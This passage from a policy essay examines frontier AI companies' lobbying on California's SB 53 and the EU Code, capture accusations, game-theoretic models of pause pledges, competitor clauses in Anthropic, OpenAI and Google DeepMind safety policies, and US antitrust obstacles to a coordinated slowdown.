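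| SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic endorsed it; two industry groups opposed it and three more would do so unless it changed | Narrowed, then signed |
| EU Code (2025) | Industry objected to compulsory outside evaluation; most leading Western developers signed, and Meta refused | Fewer compulsory risks; outside evaluation kept, with exceptions |

Anthropic, the company Sacks accuses, was late and hesitant in supporting the stricter California bill, whereas a company trying to burden its rivals with regulation would have been more enthusiastic. In August 2024, after legislators had made changes the company helped to shape, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that he was not certain (quoted in Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024). He later told KQED that he had had "mixed feelings"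 because the tests the bill required could have gone out of date quickly.

Anthropic did back the milder SB 53. The Decoder describes it as the only major AI company to do so openly, and mentions reports that OpenAI used legal threats to pressure the bill's supporters. But three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and its author, Senator Wiener, had written the stricter bill before Anthropic was willing to support it. Sacks's claim that the company is "principally responsible" for the state laws is therefore hard to defend.

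The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) is an unusually frank record of what the bill's opponents achieved. It lists ways in which legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They removed the independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They kept whistleblower protection for employees but removed it for contractors. They also dropped the requirement that companies publish risk assessments for models they use internally, and limited some kinds of safety incident to those that caused actual harm.

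This supports the theory that industry weakens rules much more than the theory that it wants strict ones. It may still not be capture as Wei and colleagues define it, because that depends on whether the changes harmed the public. The loss of the audits is the clearest candidate for such harm, since Illinois later adopted them without any obvious difficulty. The narrower definitions are more debatable, and some may have just made the law easier to follow.

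The European record is similar. Birhane and colleagues write that the drafters of the Code diluted it at each stage, until protections for human rights became optional. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed described earlier attempts to weaken the AI Act itself by raising its compute thresholds and widening its exemption for open-source models. Mistral's part in this shows that small developers also lobby and can have allies in government.

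Staff of several leading companies signed joint papers calling for outside audits while trade groups representing the technology industry worked to remove such requirements. Birhane and colleagues also report that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is among the backers of a political fund that has promised tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. The papers were probably not part of this lobbying, since they asked for more than the lobbyists wanted. But a company can benefit from the reputation its researchers' signatures bring while funding opposition to the measures they endorsed. An official who reads a joint paper should therefore ask what position each author's employer has taken on the relevant bill.

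### Exemptions and replies

Anthropic's main reply to Sacks is that the rules it supports spare small companies. Amodei says Anthropic proposed an early version of SB 53's revenue threshold, which legislators raised from $100 million to $500 million in response to the bill's opponents. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the hypothetical $10 million compliance cost would be 2% of revenue, which is a nuisance but hardly a barrier to entry. The law also lets companies release models without anyone's permission, so the comparison with a licensing office does not apply.

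This largely answers the charge for the existing state laws, but less so for future rules. In an August 2026 post on X, which Kahn summarizes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. Yet a company just above a threshold still competes with companies a hundred times larger, and an approval process would favor whoever has the most staff to deal with it. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that licensing could entrench the companies that got licenses first.

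Kahn replies to Sacks that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, and an industry with a handful of companies has less competition to lose. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator and treats capture as a serious danger. It still acknowledges that large technology firms have more often exploited existing rules than sought new ones to keep rivals out.

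Critics have in turn accused Sacks of self-interest. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes him as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments who steered policy to the industry's benefit. Wei and colleagues are also wary of companies and investors whose accusations of capture serve their own interests. But an investor in startups may be the first to notice a rule that would hurt them, so his argument deserves an answer on its merits.

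His most specific objection dates from October 2026. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said that a safety bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress and would treat any model above 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. That is a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would cross it:

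6 × 10¹¹ × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations.

Sacks accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He is right that a fixed compute threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. How much this would hurt startups depends on whether the bill also has a revenue threshold like California's, and on whether companies above the compute threshold would have to publish a document or wait for permission.

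## Shared authorship and competition between companies

A company that delays a model to finish safety work loses sales immediately and may lose staff and investors, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never hear of the delay. If its rivals carry on, it may also lose its place at the frontier without making anyone much safer. A joint text cannot prevent these losses, but it can give each company some reason to expect that the others will accept them too.

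### A two-company example

Suppose two companies, A and B, each have a powerful new model and must decide whether to delay it for safety work or release it now. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each company, with A's score first.

| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B delays, company A scores 4 by releasing and 3 by delaying. If B releases, A scores 1 by releasing and 0 by delaying. A scores 1 more by releasing whatever B does, and B faces the same choice, so both release and score 1, when each would have scored 3 if both had delayed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used that name for the AI companies' position two days after their employees published "Pacing the Frontier".

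Now suppose both companies have pledged to delay, and the penalty for breaking the pledge is 2. A company that releases scores 4 − 2 = 2 if its rival delays and 1 − 2 = −1 if its rival releases. A company that delays scores 3 and 0 in the same two cases, so delaying is better whatever the rival does. This holds for any penalty above 1. If the penalty is below 1, releasing is still better, even if both companies signed sincerely.

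A pledge may also have an exception for rivals that break their promise first. If the cost of 2 applies only when B has delayed, A should delay only if it thinks B probably will. With *p* as the probability that B delays, A expects 3*p* from delaying and

2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

from releasing, so delaying is better when *p* is above one half. For a cost *c*, the condition is *p* > 1/*c*. The companies may then both delay or both release, depending on what each believes about the other. A joint text can help by raising each company's estimate of *p*, and outside evaluators who confirm that a rival has really stopped would raise it further.

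In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that this was because no lab was confident the others would follow. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, so the labs may also have seen no point in pausing.

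The example leaves out accidents. If the company's expected loss from a disaster caused by early release is more than 1, it has a reason to delay even without a pledge. Something like this happened at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, which Axios reported Sam Altman called the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

### What could make a broken promise expensive

The evidence suggests that concern for reputation, the most obvious incentive for companies to keep their commitments, may not be enough. GovAI reports that when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, some people lost trust in its other commitments. The company evidently thought that keeping the promise would do it more harm than losing that trust. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

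Staff can put pressure on their employer by leaving. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Another safety researcher left a few months later, warning that companies that cut corners push everyone to speed up. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, cites both departures as signs of competitive pressure. Neither departure stopped companies from racing, but companies that pay so much for researchers would notice if many left at once. "Pacing the Frontier" at least gave managers a list of more than 1,100 employees who might object if a company broke its promise.

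Customers give companies a reason to be careful, because they may avoid a company after an accident, but also a reason to move fast, because they want the best model now. In September 2026 a group of consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division over an alleged agreement to slow down, saying the agreement could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)).

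Laws can directly set the financial cost of a violation. For a company with Anthropic's reported revenue of $65 billion a year, California's maximum penalty equals about eight minutes of revenue, and the European Union's equals about 11 days. Only the European Union's penalty could plausibly outweigh the gain from releasing a leading model a few weeks early.

### A race to the top?

Anthropic's strategy depends on companies gaining reputation for caution as well as losing it for carelessness. Amodei calls the aim a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety and a good policy at one company pressures the others to match it.

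There is some evidence that good ideas spread between rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies within eight months of Anthropic's first one. GovAI counts eleven companies that have followed Anthropic and finds that many modeled their policies on Anthropic's. OpenAI acknowledges in the footnotes of its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's policy partly informed its criteria for deciding which dangers to track. But the Seoul pledge and new laws also gave companies reasons to write policies.

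Exceptions spread as well. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar exception six months later. It may have copied Anthropic, or both companies may have responded to the same commercial pressure.

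After Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, GovAI feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The first evidence was mildly encouraging. Google DeepMind revised its framework two months later, and the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the new version an improvement, with new lower thresholds and a stricter security standard.

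Companies seem to match each other most readily on measures that bring more credit than burden. Publishing a policy takes little effort, and giving an outside evaluator a desk and a laptop is a small burden compared with losing a product launch. OpenAI promised an evaluator that access within about a day of Anthropic's promise. A long pause is far more expensive, and the race to the top has not yet produced a lasting promise to pause.

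### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause makes a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. All three leading developers have one, but the clauses work very differently. The table is based on Anthropic's July 2026 policy, Google DeepMind's April 2026 policy, and OpenAI's April 2025 policy, which OpenAI has said it will revise.

| Policy | Trigger | What changes | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
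| Anthropic, when it leads | It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Stricter: it delays until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead | None specific to the clause; risk reports explain decisions to proceed |
| Anthropic, when rivals are careful | Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument | Stricter: it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk, and delays if necessary | As above |
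| Anthropic, when a rival has a better safeguard | Strong evidence of a significant improvement that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Stricter: a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay | As above |
| OpenAI | Rigorous confirmation that another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Looser: the safeguards required for that capability | Public acknowledgment, and information showing that OpenAI remains more protective |
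| Google DeepMind | No fixed trigger; other public models are one factor in judging misuse risk | Looser: safeguards for outside release; security can also follow that of comparable models | None in the clause |

GovAI points out that Anthropic's old policy started with strong safeguards and let the company lower them, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards and adds to them. So Anthropic's clauses are not necessarily the strictest of the three, even though they only add duties. Neither of its promises to delay applies if Anthropic and two competitors are close together and one competitor is careless, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not all its competitors are careful. This is a large gap, because a race is likely to produce that situation.

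OpenAI's clause has the best protections. The company can relax a requirement only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of attacks and a rival releases a similar model that blocks 90%. OpenAI could then drop to 91%, provided the overall risk did not meaningfully increase, but not to 89%. A rival with the same clause could not cite OpenAI to justify weakening its own safeguards, because OpenAI's would still be more protective. The least careful company therefore sets the minimum for the others, which cannot push each other below it.

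However, the same framework also lets OpenAI take competitors into account without meeting the conditions on the competitor clause. When its internal safety group decides whether the safeguards for any release are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI could therefore give weight to a careless rival without announcing that it had changed a requirement.

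Google DeepMind's clause gives the company the most freedom, because its security can count as adequate if it matches that of other models with similar capabilities. If every company used this test, they could all stay at the security level they started from.

The main argument for competitor clauses is that if one company pauses alone, the least careful company may take the lead. Anthropic adds that developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Another argument, from GovAI, is that a rigid promise gives a company an incentive not to admit that its model has reached a threshold, since the admission could force it to pause. An openly conditional promise reduces that incentive.

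An obvious weakness of the argument is that every company can make it about another. Felstead observes that each lab may consider itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going, though they cannot all be right. Companies also know little about their rivals' unreleased models and internal safeguards, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its clauses apply.

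The case for competitor clauses is good for a year-long pause but weak for a six-week one, because a leading developer is unlikely to lose its position in six weeks. Anthropic also wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. A sensible clause would therefore permit less caution only after someone outside the company had confirmed that the trigger had occurred. Anthropic's rule comes closest of the three. If a decision to proceed relies partly on a comparison with rivals' risks, Anthropic's board and the trust that oversees the company must approve the risk report.

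### Sharing information and agreeing to slow down

Rivals would need fewer of these clauses if they could make binding promises to each other, but US antitrust law makes this difficult. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever their justification. These usually include agreements to limit output, and a joint pause takes the form of an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

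Sharing safety information is different because each company still decides for itself what to release and when. If two companies tell each other about a new jailbreak, both products become safer and customers can still choose between them, which they couldn't do if the companies agreed not to release a model before March. Even so, legal uncertainty may discourage useful cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they concentrated on models already on the market, and Felstead suggests this may have been because they feared regulators.

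The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a failed safety test leads several companies to pause. Felstead compares the legal risk of different versions:

- Each company decides alone, under public pressure. There is little risk, because there is no agreement.
- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product.
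- The companies sign a formal agreement to pause. A court might well treat this as illegal *per se*.

The features that would make a pause hold, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. In the two-company example, these features raise *c* and *p*.

Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe that would mostly harm people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation and triple damages.

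Existing antitrust exceptions help with joint research more than with pauses. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research projects under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats. Congress could remove most of the antitrust risk of a pause by requiring developers to stop at a specified threshold, because companies would then be obeying a law and not an agreement with each other. This is a reason for joint papers to ask for legislation.

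### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and it has become the main joint safety body of the leading Western developers. It publishes recommendations and technical reports that members use in their own policies. OpenAI may draw on the Forum's feedback when deciding which dangers to track, and Google DeepMind lists the reports among the work that informs its framework.

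The Forum's brief on chains of thought did not commit its members to anything. This limits what the Forum can achieve, but it also avoids the kind of agreement that courts punish most readily. A stronger brief might set common technical standards. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* collected the views of antitrust experts, one of whom thought that a standard-setting organization could address safety concerns within existing law. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The Forum could face that suspicion because its members include the largest developers, which could afford to meet standards that smaller companies could not.

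### The request for a waiver

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rival companies could have certain conversations about safety. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, the company's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

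The consumers' lawsuit followed on September 18. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the lawsuit treats Amodei's essay as an offer, Altman's reply as an acceptance, and the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk. The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and it does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

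The public exchange is weak evidence of an agreement because it set no specific limits. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs, unless the companies were only sharing safety information. Even a weak case may affect what executives say, since they now know that praising a rival's call for caution can help someone sue them.

American officials have been hostile to the waiver. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later dismissed the companies' efforts as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which describes a request for a broad exemption covering a coordinated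 slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse but also propose a structure for safety talks.

Ferguson's suspicion is fair for a broad exemption, which could protect large companies from competition while new rules kept others out. It is less persuasive as an objection to letting companies discuss specific dangers. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a bipartisan bill from July that would exempt only the sharing of threat information. The bill would not cover a joint slowdown.

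Official guidance seems more likely than a waiver. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, and have since opened an inquiry into such collaboration. Most experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies how it views a particular plan. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

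The European Union has no equivalent waiver. It abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and its only soft safe harbor since then for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability, according to Constantin, who adds that nobody had asked the EU for clearance. An American waiver would not protect the companies from European competition law, so agreeing to a slowdown could still be legally risky for them in the EU.

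### Companies that do not sign

Even a lawful agreement binds only the companies that join it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, is not among the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments. Sacks objected to a testing agency on the grounds that China would not accept the same limits, and his objection applies to private agreements too.

An outsider matters most when it is close to the frontier. If A and B both delay for six months, they give up little to a company two years behind, but one three months behind may overtake them. Anthropic's clauses reflect this by counting only competitors that have a highly capable model or will soon have one. In a post archived by The Code, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would slow only the very best models and leave those catching up unconstrained. This is a good answer to the charge that pacing protects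 the leaders, but a slower company could later reach the same dangerous capabilities without having accepted the same limits.

Open-weight models make the problem harder, because users can remove a model's safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies. One such model with a dangerous capability could trigger OpenAI's competitor clause permanently. OpenAI would then have to remain more protective than a model with no working safeguards, which would require very little. Its main remaining constraint would be its promise not to meaningfully increase the overall risk. Such a model would also count in favor of release under Google DeepMind's policy.

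Safeguards on the leading models still give defenders time. If an open-weight developer took eight months to match a model that can find serious software flaws, defenders would have eight months to use the restricted model to fix them. If the leading companies jointly delayed a release, they could lengthen that period only if the delay did not also give the open-weight developer time to catch up.
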